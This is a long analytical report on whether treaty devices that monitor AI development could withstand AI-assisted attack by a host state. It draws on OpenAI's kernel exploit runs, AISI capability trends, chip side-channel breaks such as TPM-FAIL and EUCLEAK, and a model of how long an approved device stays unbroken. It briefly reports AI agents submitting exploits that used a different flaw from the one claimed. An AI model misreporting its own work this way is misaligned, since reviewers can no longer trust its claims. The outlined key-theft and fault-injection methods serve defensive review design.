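OpenAI ran the largest search so far in October 2026, on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on many phones, servers and embedded devices. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the stages. One group of AI agents selected the security-relevant code that an ordinary user can reach, about 7% of the kernel. A second group found 2,308 possible bugs in that code within 12 hours. Other agents then triggered 1,724 of these on isolated virtual machines in 30 hours, and a final group wrote 1,169 working exploits for 948 distinct flaws. Each exploit lets a person who can already run programs on a machine take complete control of it.

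The run cost $1.21 million, or about $1,280 per flaw. OpenAI's researchers still had to check the agents' claims. In an earlier run, 20 of 200 successful exploits used a different flaw from the one the agent was supposed to use. A reviewer who accepted such a report would repair the wrong code, though an attacker would control the machine whichever flaw the exploit used.

Progress during the year was rapid. In June, The Hacker News (2026) reported 24 exploits of this kind from OpenAI's work on Linux. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* reports that an OpenAI model produced 166 in July for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. By October the number was almost six times as high, and the cost per exploit had fallen by more than half. OpenAI changed more than the model, so part of the gain may come from better tools and a larger budget.

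OpenAI also tested a hardened version of the kernel that exposes less code to an attacker. On that version, the system produced 21 exploits in 112 hours for $32,936, or about $1,570 each. It produced far fewer exploits than on the standard kernel, but OpenAI also spent far less, and each exploit cost only about a fifth more. These figures suggest that running a stripped-down Linux on a monitor would not by itself make an exploit too expensive for a state. The attacker would still need a way to run a program on the monitor, which OpenAI's test assumed was possible but a sealed device should prevent.

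### False alarms and commercial interests

The three large searches confirmed very different shares of what the AI had flagged, largely because they required different kinds of proof.

| Search | What the AI worked from | Share confirmed | Proof required | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forescout, ten network stacks | Source code and some compiled code | 27% of initial findings | Testing and expert review | Help Net Security |
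| Finite State, 35 firmware images | Compiled code | 8% of screened candidates for one class of flaw | Repeatable demonstration on the shipped code | Finite State |
| OpenAI, Linux kernel | Source code | 75% of candidates | Agents trigger the bug on a virtual machine | Help Net Security |

OpenAI attributed only 3% of its unreproduced findings to mistaken analysis by the model, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. The academic paper *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (2025) describes FirmHive, a system that assigns parts of a firmware image to a growing tree of AI agents. FirmHive identified 1,802 vulnerabilities, roughly one and a half times as many as the best existing tools found. Its precision was 71%, meaning that about three in ten reports were wrong.

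A host with a copy of the monitor can discard false alarms by testing them in private, but they are a much bigger nuisance in a joint review. If an AI system flagged 300 possible flaws in a network tap, the two governments would have to resolve each one before approving the design, and either could use a doubtful finding to delay a treaty it disliked. Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's head of research, told ITPro in *Brace yourselves for a vulnerability explosion, Forescout warns* that manufacturers already struggle to sort real reports from false ones.

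All five companies behind the main results gain from them. Forescout and Finite State sell protection against the flaws they describe, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell the models. TechRadar thought OpenAI's report read partly like marketing for an unnamed model. Companies also have little reason to publish searches that found nothing, so the published results probably make AI look more reliable than it is.

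The flaws are harder to dismiss, because people outside the companies have confirmed many of them. Siemens identified building controllers affected by Forescout's findings, and server manufacturers issued corrected firmware for the EDK II flaw. Linux maintainers had patched 61 of OpenAI's 948 findings by the end of its analysis, though some of those 61 may have been known already. It therefore seems reasonable to accept that AI finds real flaws in this kind of software at low cost, and to treat the companies' success rates and comparisons with human work as less certain.

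### The measured trend

Company results are a poor measure of how fast AI is improving because the model, tools and targets change from one search to the next. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that doesn't sell models, tries to hold more of these constant. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses self-contained tasks, each with an estimate of how long a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in expert time, that it completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes.

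If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. AISI estimated in November 2025 that *d* was 8 months and in February 2026 that it was 4.7. Over a year, the first estimate implies growth by a factor of 2.8 and the second by a factor of 5.9, so the choice between them matters a lot when planning a long approval. The February estimate is fairly stable when any single model is left out, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

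Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did considerably better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend, because its tasks had become too easy. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time within AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). AISI sets this limit to keep results comparable. Without it, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

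Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, separately estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The estimate used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. When Lyptus raised one model's budget from two million to ten million tokens, the model's horizon at a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. States can afford large budgets, so tests with tight token limits probably understate what a hostile host could do.

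AISI's most recent result, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, comes from a different kind of test, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title took control of the research part of the network in every completed run, 23 in all according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older OpenAI model failed every time. The newer of the two models that succeeded typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

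The test had important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, one standard Windows protection was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A network of Windows machines also gives an attacker many services to combine, whereas a monitoring device might have only one or two.

AISI's work is still relevant to firmware. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that AISI's shorter tasks include vulnerability research, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) and cryptography, and an attacker would need all three against a monitor. But each task contains a weakness to find, and a well-made monitor may have none that the host can reach. The time horizon also measures how much human work a model can do unaided, so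 a doubling of the horizon does not mean that the model finds twice as many flaws in a given device. Reviewers can still use the trend to discount reassurances based on effort. If they approve a device because an attack would take an expert three months, they should not expect that judgement to last until the device is in service.

The trend also affects states without a leading AI company. AISI found that models whose weights anyone can download trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber tests, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Help Net Security reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects such models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027. A host could remove the safeguards from one of these models and run it in a closed building, and no AI company would see what the host was searching for.

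### Applying the results to a treaty monitor

A treaty host would probably have the monitor's source code as well as a copy of the device. Forescout's results suggest that keeping the code secret would cost a hostile state a few thousand dollars more (six times $935 is about $5,600), and it would also make the reviewers' work harder. The parties therefore gain little security by hiding source code from each other. Common components also help the host. It can start searching EDK II or a popular network stack for flaws before the monitor's design is final, and it benefits from everything that others publish about them.

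A monitor's small codebase helps the defender. According to ENTER.CO, OpenAI's agents audited about 2.8 million lines of the kernel. The 948 exploitable flaws amount to about 0.34 per thousand lines. If flaws occurred independently and at the same rate in a monitor's firmware, the chance of at least one in *L* thousand lines would be 1 − e^(−0.34*L*). That gives 97% for 10,000 lines and 29% for 1,000 lines. If careful engineers made a tenth as many mistakes per line, the chances would fall to 29% and 3%.

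This calculation is only a rough guide. It may overstate the risk because OpenAI counted flaws that the user of a general-purpose computer could exploit, and the host should have no account on the monitor. It may also understate the risk, since OpenAI's agents surely missed some flaws and a monitor that handles complicated data could have more mistakes per line than the kernel. In this estimate, cutting the code from 10,000 lines to 1,000 helps as much as reducing mistakes per line tenfold. But smaller code is also cheaper to search. At OpenAI's average cost of about 43 cents per line, searching 10,000 lines would cost about $4,300, and a state could repeat the search hundreds of times for the price of the October run.

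Access matters as much as size. To exploit each flaw in these studies, an attacker needed a route for data, such as a network packet, a memory card, an update file or a user account. An assessor can list everything the host can send to the monitor, then identify the code that handles it. For a sealed camera with no network connection, the list might include only the scene in front of the lens, the power supply and perhaps a memory card.

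A network tap cannot be isolated in this way, because it has to process traffic that the host chooses. A tap that only computed hashes could hash each packet without interpreting its contents. Cankaya and colleagues' tap also re-times packets and overwrites spare header fields, so it has to interpret part of what the host sends. A review should concentrate on how the tap handles that part.

The tap would use fixed-function circuits, with no program to take over and no command interpreter, which rules out many of the flaws that Forescout and Finite State found. It could still contain a logic flaw. For example, a rare sequence of packets might cause the tap to leave one packet out of its hash, which would let the host send data that nobody could later check. Forescout's system was weak at finding logic flaws, but that weakness may not last. In AISI's December test, the models formed hypotheses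 about unfamiliar systems and designed experiments to test them, much as a person looking for a logic flaw would. None of the company searches described here examined circuit designs, so the low risk is an untested inference from how such circuits work. If the parties add an ordinary processor to manage the tap, the evidence from ordinary firmware applies fully to that processor.

A crash or a gap in the hashes could expose a cheating host. Most of these studies counted an exploit as successful whether or not anyone would have noticed it. Hiding the attack adds work, though the host can rehearse on its own copy of the device.

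For a monitor that runs Linux or commercial firmware and accepts data from the host, it is prudent to assume that a capable state will find an exploitable flaw within weeks of looking. For a small fixed-function tap, the evidence is too thin to support any estimate of how long this would take. The parties could get better evidence by having independent engineers put realistic mistakes, including logic errors, into copies of the tap's design, and having a second team search for them with the best AI available. The share of mistakes found would give the reviewers a success rate for their own device, which they now have to guess from results on routers and network stacks.

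## Testing against side-channel and physical attacks

A monitor can leak its signing key through a side channel even if its firmware has no bugs. A host could then use the key to sign false pictures or hashes on its own computers and send them in place of the real ones. The monitor could be unaltered, so inspectors who took it apart might find nothing wrong.

The host can't get this key from its own copy of the monitor, because each installed unit should hold a different key. To steal it, the host normally has to observe or interfere with the unit while it is in service, and inspectors might notice.

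### How the attacks work

Side-channel analysis relies on averages. Suppose a chip takes slightly longer to sign a picture when a certain bit of its secret key is 1. Other activity on the chip hides the difference in any single measurement, but not in the average of many. If a single measurement varies randomly by about σ and the difference is Δ, the number of measurements an attacker needs grows as (σ/Δ)². When the noise is a hundred times larger than the difference, an attacker needs about 10,000 measurements, and doubling the noise quadruples that. Shielding and random delays therefore slow an attack without removing the leak. A better defence is to write the code so that its running time doesn't depend on the key, but programmers often get this wrong.

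The hard part of fault injection is finding settings that work. An attacker using a laser or an electromagnetic pulse might have to choose among 1,000 moments, 50 strengths and 400 positions above the chip. That makes 20 million combinations, and trying them all at ten a second would take 23 days. Failed attempts often crash the chip, which hardly matters on the host's own copy, but repeated crashes of an installed monitor would look suspicious.

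An attacker who opens the enclosure is close enough to use either method, or to attach wires to the connections between chips. The attacker must then close the enclosure so that the seals pass inspection.

### What AI can speed up

All three attacks have roughly the same stages. The host obtains sample devices, takes measurements, analyses them and then repeats the attack on the installed monitor without being noticed.

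AI helps least with obtaining samples, which are physical objects. The host of a jointly developed monitor already has some. Measurement also requires equipment, and it takes time because a chip produces signatures only at its own speed. However, software can choose better settings. In the fault injection example, a search program that learned from earlier attempts and needed to try only 1% of the combinations would finish in under six hours instead of 23 days.

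Machine learning has been used longest for analysis. For about a decade, researchers have trained neural networks on measurements from a device whose key they know, then used the networks to recover keys from other measurements. The networks can handle measurements that don't line up in time better than older statistical methods can. The host's copy of the monitor is well suited to this training. However, much of the research uses public collections of measurements from simple chips, which are a poor guide to how long it would take to attack a well-protected product.

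There is little public evidence on AI agents in this field. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how much time they save in a complete physical attack on a certified chip. AISI's doubling times come from tasks that a model can do entirely on a computer, so they don't apply to work at a laboratory bench.

Faster analysis can shorten an attack only by the time that analysis takes. Suppose an attack takes 40 weeks, with 20 spent on samples and measurements and 20 on analysis. If AI made the analysis ten times faster, the attack would take 22 weeks, and even instant analysis would leave 20. A planner with a sound estimate of the physical work can therefore set a limit on the benefit of faster analysis without guessing how good AI will become.

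The last stage depends mostly on the building's physical security. A host that needs to hold a probe beside the chip for five minutes must evade the seals, cameras and guards for that long, however good its software is.

### Certified chips that researchers later broke

Independent laboratories already test security chips against side-channel attacks, mostly under an international scheme called Common Criteria. Several certified products later turned out to have serious leaks.

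A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a component designed to keep a computer's keys away from the rest of the machine, even if an attacker controls the operating system. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues timed how long TPMs took to produce signatures. They recovered the key from Intel's firmware TPM in less than two minutes, using about 1,300 signatures. They also recovered the key from a separate TPM chip made by STMicroelectronics, using fewer than 40,000 signatures. That chip was certified at Common Criteria level EAL4+, and the certification requirements explicitly covered timing attacks.

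The leak came from a random number that the signing method uses once per signature. Signing was faster when this number began with several zeros. About one number in 2^*l* begins with *l* zeros, and each signature made with such a number reveals roughly *l* bits of information about a 256-bit key. An attacker therefore needs at least 256/*l* of these signatures, which means collecting about 2^*l* × 256/*l* signatures in total. That is 1,024 for *l* = 4 and 8,192 for *l* = 8, and noise raises the number needed in practice.

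Treaty monitors produce signatures all day. A camera that signed a picture every ten minutes would produce 1,300 signatures in nine days and 40,000 in about nine months. A network tap that signed ten hashes a second would reach 40,000 in just over an hour. If a monitor had a similar flaw and the host could time its signatures precisely, the host could collect enough timings to recover the key without opening the device. Timing the signatures from outside the device may be enough. In one test, Moghimi and colleagues recovered a server's key by timing 45,000 connections over a local network.

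Intel explained that its TPM used an outdated version of the company's cryptographic library. Intel received the report in February 2019 and issued corrected firmware in November. STMicroelectronics learned of its flaw in May 2019, and by September the researchers had confirmed that an updated chip resisted their attack.

EUCLEAK, a flaw in Infineon's security chips, went unnoticed for much longer. NinjaLab, the hardware security laboratory that found it, says it survived 14 years and about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level. The running time of a calculation again depended on a secret, but this time the attacker had to record electromagnetic signals close to the chip. A few minutes of recording were enough to extract the key from a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to websites.

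If each of the 80 evaluations had had an independent 5% chance of noticing the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been 0.95^80, or less than 2%. So either each evaluation was very unlikely to find it, or the evaluators tended to miss the same things. The products all used Infineon's cryptographic library, so an evaluator may have had little reason to re-examine what others had already passed. A treaty reviewer given a long list of certificates should ask how many of them involved a fresh search for leaks.

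NinjaLab found EUCLEAK by first studying a programmable card built on a similar Infineon chip to work out how the signing code behaved, then moving to the YubiKey. A treaty host would not need a substitute device, since it would have the monitor's design and code. This is a reason to expect AI-assisted reverse engineering to help the host less than it helps an outsider.

Kondziela (2025) writes in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* that the security company NCC Group received a request to reproduce the attack in late 2024, soon after its disclosure. GCVE (2024), a public catalogue of security flaws, describes EUCLEAK as requiring physical access and expensive equipment. The entry includes an assessment by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which recorded no exploitation at the time of publication and classed the attack as not automatable. These findings give ordinary users good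 reason not to worry, and NinjaLab itself advises people to keep using their keys. They are much less reassuring for a treaty monitor, which would spend years on the premises of a state that can afford the equipment.

Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, replaced Infineon's cryptographic library with its own in May 2024. Owners can't update the firmware on keys they already have, so the change helped only buyers of new ones. Infineon had prepared a corrected library, but NinjaLab believed it had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation when the flaw became public. If so, a customer who required a certificate may have had to choose between a certified library with a known flaw and a corrected one without a certificate.

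ROCA, an earlier flaw in Infineon chips, could be exploited without any measurements. The chips created encryption keys from prime numbers with a special structure, which let an attacker work out the private key from the public one. Moghimi and colleagues describe the attack as passive. Guards, seals and shielding would not protect against a flaw like this, because the attacker needs only the public key, which the device publishes.

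In 2025, academic researchers described three attacks on confidential computing, the feature that shields data from a server's own operator. Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail all used inexpensive hardware placed on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. The processor encrypts what it stores there, but without a fresh random element each time, so an attacker can recognise or reuse old encrypted data. A software update can't remove this weakness. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that processors use to prove that they are genuine. Intel and AMD don't promise protection against this kind of physical access, which the party under suspicion would have under an AI treaty.

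### Six reasons to doubt security features in AI chips

Baker and colleagues give six reasons not to rely on security features inside AI chips, and these cases support their argument. They also argue that separate monitoring devices avoid the worst of the difficulties. The last column of the table below applies that argument to a simple monitor under guard.

| Reason for doubt | Explanation | Would a separate, guarded monitor avoid it? |
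|---|---|---|
| Mixed track record | Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' security features | No. Dedicated security devices have failed too |
| Weak security practices | Chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products | Yes, if the parties pay for such attacks |
| Performance competes with security | Protection can slow a chip down or delay its release | Mostly. A monitor does not have to run AI |
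| Untrusted supply chain | The inspecting party may distrust the designer or manufacturer | Partly. It can choose its own supplier |
| Untrusted surroundings | The operator may control the building and the network | Partly. Guards can limit physical access |
| Hard to repair | Flaws in hardware usually remain for the life of the chip | Partly. A small monitor is easier to replace than an expensive AI chip |

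The evidence for the first reason comes partly from interviews. One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that whenever researchers had got hold of a hardware security module, a component dedicated to protecting keys, they had broken its guarantees. This is anecdotal, but Baker and colleagues also cite Intel's count of 55 flaws found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. That count is hard to interpret, because a high number can mean that a product is weak or that many people are examining it. Some products have also improved. Public methods for bypassing secure boot on iPhones were common in the early to mid-2010s, but by 2024 they worked only on phones whose software was several years old.

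The authors write that a graduate student broke Intel's TPM despite its "high security certification", but Moghimi and colleagues say the EAL4+ certificate belonged to STMicroelectronics' chip. The corrected example is more useful to a reviewer because the certified chip was a separate component dedicated to security, much like the devices that Baker and colleagues prefer.

They report that Intel's own staff found all 21 hardware flaws the company disclosed for 2024, and that Nvidia had no programme to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Companies with such programmes rarely offered more than $100,000, even for a critical hardware flaw, so a state that wanted to cheat on a major treaty could easily outbid them.

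Many of the interviewed experts wanted AI chips to contain hardware security modules, which leading chips lack. But these modules can be vulnerable too. GCVE lists the YubiHSM 2, a commercial hardware security module, among the products affected by EUCLEAK. Separating the security functions also exposes the wires between components. Moghimi and colleagues report that earlier researchers eavesdropped on the connection between a TPM and the main processor, and interfered with some TPM functions by short-circuiting its pins.

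Baker and colleagues acknowledge the poor record of dedicated devices, but argue that problems of complexity, suppliers and commercial incentives are less severe when a device has only one job. This seems right, though a device outside the AI chip has to infer what the chip is doing, and a network tap is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the key. Baker and colleagues also accept that existing features inside AI chips may turn out to be secure enough. A reasonable treaty could use both dedicated devices and on-chip features, as long as the inspectors' conclusions didn't depend on the AI chip alone.

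### What guards can prevent

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) summarises a workshop that included hardware security researchers. It lists protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. Cankaya, who is more pessimistic, doubts that anyone will soon have full assurance against tampering by a highly capable adversary whose methods are partly unknown, so his system requires physical guarding.

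In his scheme, cameras, sensors or guards would continuously watch who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, the cables to the monitors and the outside perimeter. Sensors would also listen for unusual radio or acoustic signals from the host's servers. Inspectors would check seals and analog parts at random intervals. They could take some parts, such as fibre splitters, to a laboratory at short notice, so he wants these to be replaceable while the system is running.

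Guarding works well against EUCLEAK-style attacks, which need a probe near the chip, and against devices attached to memory. It works less well where the host has a legitimate connection to the monitor. The host supplies the electricity and could measure the current far from the guarded room. Kimpson's test used a current probe to infer what an AI chip was doing, and a host could use the same technique on the monitor. The host also receives a copy of everything the network tap sends, so it can time the messages. In Cankaya's design, the host's equipment re-times the tap's messages before they leave the building. This stops the tap from leaking the host's secrets but does not hide the original timing from the host.

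The host could also steal a device's key during certification. It insists on examining devices in private, and a few minutes alone with a flawed chip could be enough. In MacArthur and colleagues' procedure, the host certifies several copies before the inspecting party chooses one. This prevents the theft only if the copies don't yet contain the keys they will use in service. The parties could have the chosen unit generate its key after the host's last private examination, while both sides are present. They would also need to check how the unit generates the key, because a flawed method can produce weak keys, as in the ROCA vulnerability.

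A stolen key is less useful if the host can't replace the monitor's messages. Cankaya's tap would receive a copy of what the host forwards and could detect a substitution. But it would have to report the problem to the inspecting party, and he leaves open how best to secure that line. Guarding the cable and cross-checking separately made devices may therefore be as important as guarding the monitor.

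The host may see guards as spies, and either side could try to bribe them. Cankaya suggests that guards should have diverse backgrounds and watch one another. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear arms control, where the host's representatives have accompanied inspectors for decades. Cameras would reduce the number of people needed, but a camera is also a monitoring device, with firmware and a key to protect.

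### What a vulnerability review should test

A review should begin with everything the host can observe or influence without opening the enclosure. For a network tap, that includes the timing of each message, the supply current, radio emissions through the case and the host's own choice of traffic. Reviewers should test these on the complete device, since even a well-tested chip can leak information in a new way when connected to a different power supply.

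A common test for leaks compares two groups of measurements, one taken while the device processes a fixed value and the other while it processes random ones. Reviewers calculate

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

where *m* is the average of each group, *s* its standard deviation and *n* the number of measurements. They usually treat a *t* above 4.5 or below −4.5 as evidence of a leak. For a given leak, *t* grows with the square root of the number of measurements. A leak that gives a *t* of about 1 after 10,000 measurements, and so passes the test, would give about 10 after a million.

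Reviewers should therefore base the number of measurements on how many the host could collect, which may be far more than laboratories normally use. A tap that signed ten hashes a second would produce about 315 million signatures a year. The parties can reduce the number made with each key by changing keys often. If the tap used each key for only a million signatures, reviewers could test well beyond that limit. They would still have to allow for the host's better probes or methods of analysis.

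To pass a fault injection test, a monitor should either keep working correctly when someone disturbs its power supply or stop and record the event. It should never sign a wrong result. Reviewers also need to know how often the monitor stops by accident, because a host could otherwise explain failed attacks as ordinary faults. The host, in turn, worries that a malicious monitor could leak one bit of information each time it failed on purpose. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on such failures, after which the parties would investigate. He also asks readers what would make hardware secure against fault injection, so his design leaves that question open.

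To test an enclosure, one team could open and reseal some units, mix them with untouched ones, and have inspectors try to tell them apart. If the inspectors caught all 30 opened units, reviewers could say with 95% confidence only that the inspectors would miss fewer than about one in ten. Showing that they would miss fewer than one in a hundred, at the same confidence, would require catching 299 out of 299. That may be affordable for a cheap seal but not for a complete monitor. The team opening the units should have the same drawings and practice units as the host.

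Reviewers can use a chip's certificate as a starting point for their own tests. They need to know which version of the cryptographic library the laboratory examined, which attacks it tried and whether anyone has published a new one since. The Intel case suggests they should also check that the finished device contains the current library.

Outside laboratories should then attack complete units. An expert told Baker and colleagues about a hardware security laboratory that does about 90% of its attack testing on open designs, because they are much easier to study and their makers are more willing to respond. A jointly developed monitor could attract similar scrutiny if the parties published its design, although publication would also help other attackers.

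At least one team should attack the device using the best available AI for analysis and choosing settings, and another should attack the same device without it. Comparing their results would begin to supply the evidence now missing. For each successful attack, the teams should record how many sample devices they used, how long they worked on them, how many signatures they collected and how many minutes they needed beside the final unit. An inspecting party could compare those minutes with the time its guards take to notice an intruder. When better AI becomes available, the party could repeat the analysis without taking all the measurements again.

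## Calculating how long an approved device can be trusted

An approval certificate describes a device on the day of its last test. An inspecting party also has to judge how likely the host is to have compromised the device by a later date. A simple model from reliability engineering gives a rough estimate. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a treaty monitor.

### A simple exposure model

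Let *h*(*t*) be the discovery rate, meaning the chance per year that the host finds a working exploit, given that it does not have one already. The clock starts at the design freeze, long before installation, because a host that shares the design can search for flaws from then on. The probability that the host has found no exploit by time *T* is

*S*(*T*) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ *h*(*t*) d*t*)

Suppose approval takes five years and the device then serves for ten. Five years is not pessimistic, since the IAEA's surveillance camera took nearly eight years to go from the planned end of detailed design to field installation. If the discovery rate stays at 5% a year, the device has a 78% chance (e^(−0.25)) of being unbroken when it enters service and a 47% chance (e^(−0.75)) when it retires at year 15.

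If the rate starts at 5% and doubles every two years, then *h*(*t*) = 0.05 × 2^(*t*/2) and the integral is about 0.144 × (2^(*T*/2) − 1). The probability that the device is still unbroken is then 51% at fielding, 23% at year 7 and about 1% at year 10, halfway through its service.

| Starting rate | Growth | Year 5 (fielding) | Year 7 | Year 10 | Year 15 (retirement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | None | 78% | 70% | 61% | 47% |
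| 5% a year | Doubles every 4 years | 67% | 51% | 26% | 3% |
| 5% a year | Doubles every 2 years | 51% | 23% | 1% | Almost 0 |
| 0.5% a year | None | 98% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| 0.5% a year | Doubles every 2 years | 94% | 86% | 64% | 7% |

How long a device can be trusted depends mainly on whether exploits are found at a growing rate. If the rate is constant, engineers who cut it tenfold get a device that is probably still secure at retirement. If it doubles every two years, the same cut leaves a 7% chance that the device is still secure by then, because each halving of the starting rate extends the time the device can be trusted by at most one doubling time, here two years.

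Growth in the yearly risk of a break also makes slow approval more harmful. If the risk stays at 5%, the inspecting party can expect about 6.1 unbroken years out of ten years of service, and shortening approval from five years to one would raise that to 7.5. If the risk starts at 5% and doubles every two years, the same change would raise the expected unbroken years from 1.0 to 4.0.

Nobody knows the real growth rate. AISI's doubling time of under five months would suggest much faster growth than doubling every two years, but it measures the length of tasks, and no study has shown how to convert that into a discovery rate.

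### How often searchers find the same flaw

Studies of rediscovery come closest to measuring the discovery rate. They examine how long it takes for someone else to find a flaw that one person secretly knows about.

The best-known figures come from RAND's 2017 study of a private collection of zero-days (flaws unknown to the product's maker). Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* defines the collision rate as the percentage of these flaws that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. That rate was about 5.7% after a year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. The average flaw lasted 6.9 years before a patch or an upgrade ended its usefulness. The Intercept (2017) reported that about a quarter lasted a decade or longer and another quarter lasted less than 18 months.

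Those lifetimes fit a constant rate fairly well. At a constant rate with an average of 6.9 years, 23% of flaws would last more than ten years and 20% would last less than 18 months. So the top row of the table reasonably describes the years when people did most of the searching, except that its 5% is optimistic, because RAND's 5.7% applies to each flaw. If a device had ten flaws and the host had a 5.7% chance of finding each one in the first year, the host would have a 44% chance of finding at least one that year.

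Even these older figures were disputed. Motherboard quoted Brown, a practitioner at the security company Exodus, who put the average life of a zero-day at closer to one year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated that 12.7% of the flaws in its data had more than one finder, with 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android. For both products, over 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* objected that RAND counted flaws becoming public, while the worrying case is an adversary that finds a flaw and keeps it secret. This objection matters more for treaties because a treaty host would keep the flaws it found secret.

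AI seems to have made rediscovery much more common. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now says to treat any bug found with AI as public, because such bugs surface "simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained of "enormous duplication" on its security list, according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. Google and Anthropic's independent discovery of the EDK II flaw fits this pattern. So does a flaw in the programming language PHP, which three parties reported within six weeks in October 2026, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint with authors from the American standards agency NIST.

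None of this gives an annual rate, but a hacking contest at least gives a total number of attempts to measure against. At Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026, where Trend Micro found that most contestants had used AI agents, five teams attacked OpenAI's coding tool Codex and four attacked Anthropic's Claude Code. Trend Micro counted one collision, meaning an attempt that relied on a flaw that was not unique, against Codex and two against Claude Code, or three in nine attempts. The sample is tiny, and contest rules also count a flaw as a collision if somebody knew of it beforehand.

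A high rediscovery rate helps a monitor before the freeze, because reviewers are removing the same flaws the host would have found. If reviewers had already removed 90% of what the host would find, a discovery rate of 5% would fall to 0.5%. After the freeze, a high rate is bad, because the host probably already has any flaw a reviewer finds.

The benefit lasts only while both sides have similar tools, and two rediscovery tests from 2026 show why. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) asked ten inexpensive models to find 95 flaws that the AI system of their company, AISLE, had already found in eight open-source projects. The best model found 65 in four passes, and a single pass found on average 68% of what four passes did. Mixing models worked better than repeating one. Twelve passes shared among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while the best model's four passes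 cost $128.

Yet 40 passes by all ten models, each with a short briefing on the code, missed 11 of the 95 flaws. A single pass found slightly over a third on average. If every flaw had been equally easy to find, 40 independent passes would have found them all, so some flaws are evidently almost impossible for a whole class of models to find. Nine of the 11 were in C, the language of most firmware. The share of such flaws is probably higher in practice, because Simecek and colleagues told the models which files to search and could test them only on flaws that some AI had already found.

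*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested models on six harder flaws, all linked to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. When given the right file, GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. According to the paper, search budgets and tools may explain part of the gap between these models and Mythos Preview. A reviewer who relied on Kimi K2 could have approved in good faith code that contained all six flaws.

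### Whether reviewers can find every flaw first

A serious weakness of the exposure model is that it treats the supply of flaws as endless, so the probability falls towards zero for every device, however small. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that any fixed system has a finite number of vulnerabilities. Defenders can also use the same AI as the host to search for flaws before a device is fielded, and they may find them all.

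*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) gives an equation for how the number of undiscovered flaws in a system changes over time. The rate of change equals the rate at which new flaws are introduced, minus the rate at which flaws are discovered, minus the rate at which they are removed in some other way, such as by deleting code. If nobody introduces new flaws, the number eventually falls to zero. A frozen device gets no new code, which should give it an advantage over a web browser that changes every month, but a discovered flaw stays in the device until somebody repairs it. The host's secret discoveries lead to no repairs, and the inspecting party's discoveries after the freeze lead to repairs only once both governments have approved a change. The search before the freeze therefore accounts for most of the flaws that are both found and repaired.

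If a device is expected to contain ten flaws and reviewers find and repair 90% of them, one flaw is expected to remain. If the number remaining follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, the chance that none remains is e^(−1), or 37%. Forescout's search rediscovered 40% of known flaws. At that rate, six flaws would be expected to remain, and the chance that none does would be about 0.2%.

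The exposure model needs only a small change to allow for this. Let μ be the expected number of flaws after review, and let *F*(*T*) be the probability that the host has found any particular one of them by time *T*. Then

*S*(*T*) = exp(−μ × *F*(*T*))

Since *F* can't exceed 1, the result never falls below e^(−μ), however capable the host's AI becomes. The next table assumes the host's rate for each remaining flaw starts at 5% a year and doubles every two years.

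| Expected flaws after review | Unbroken at year 5 | At year 10 | At year 15 | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1 | 61% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 91% | 90% | 90% |

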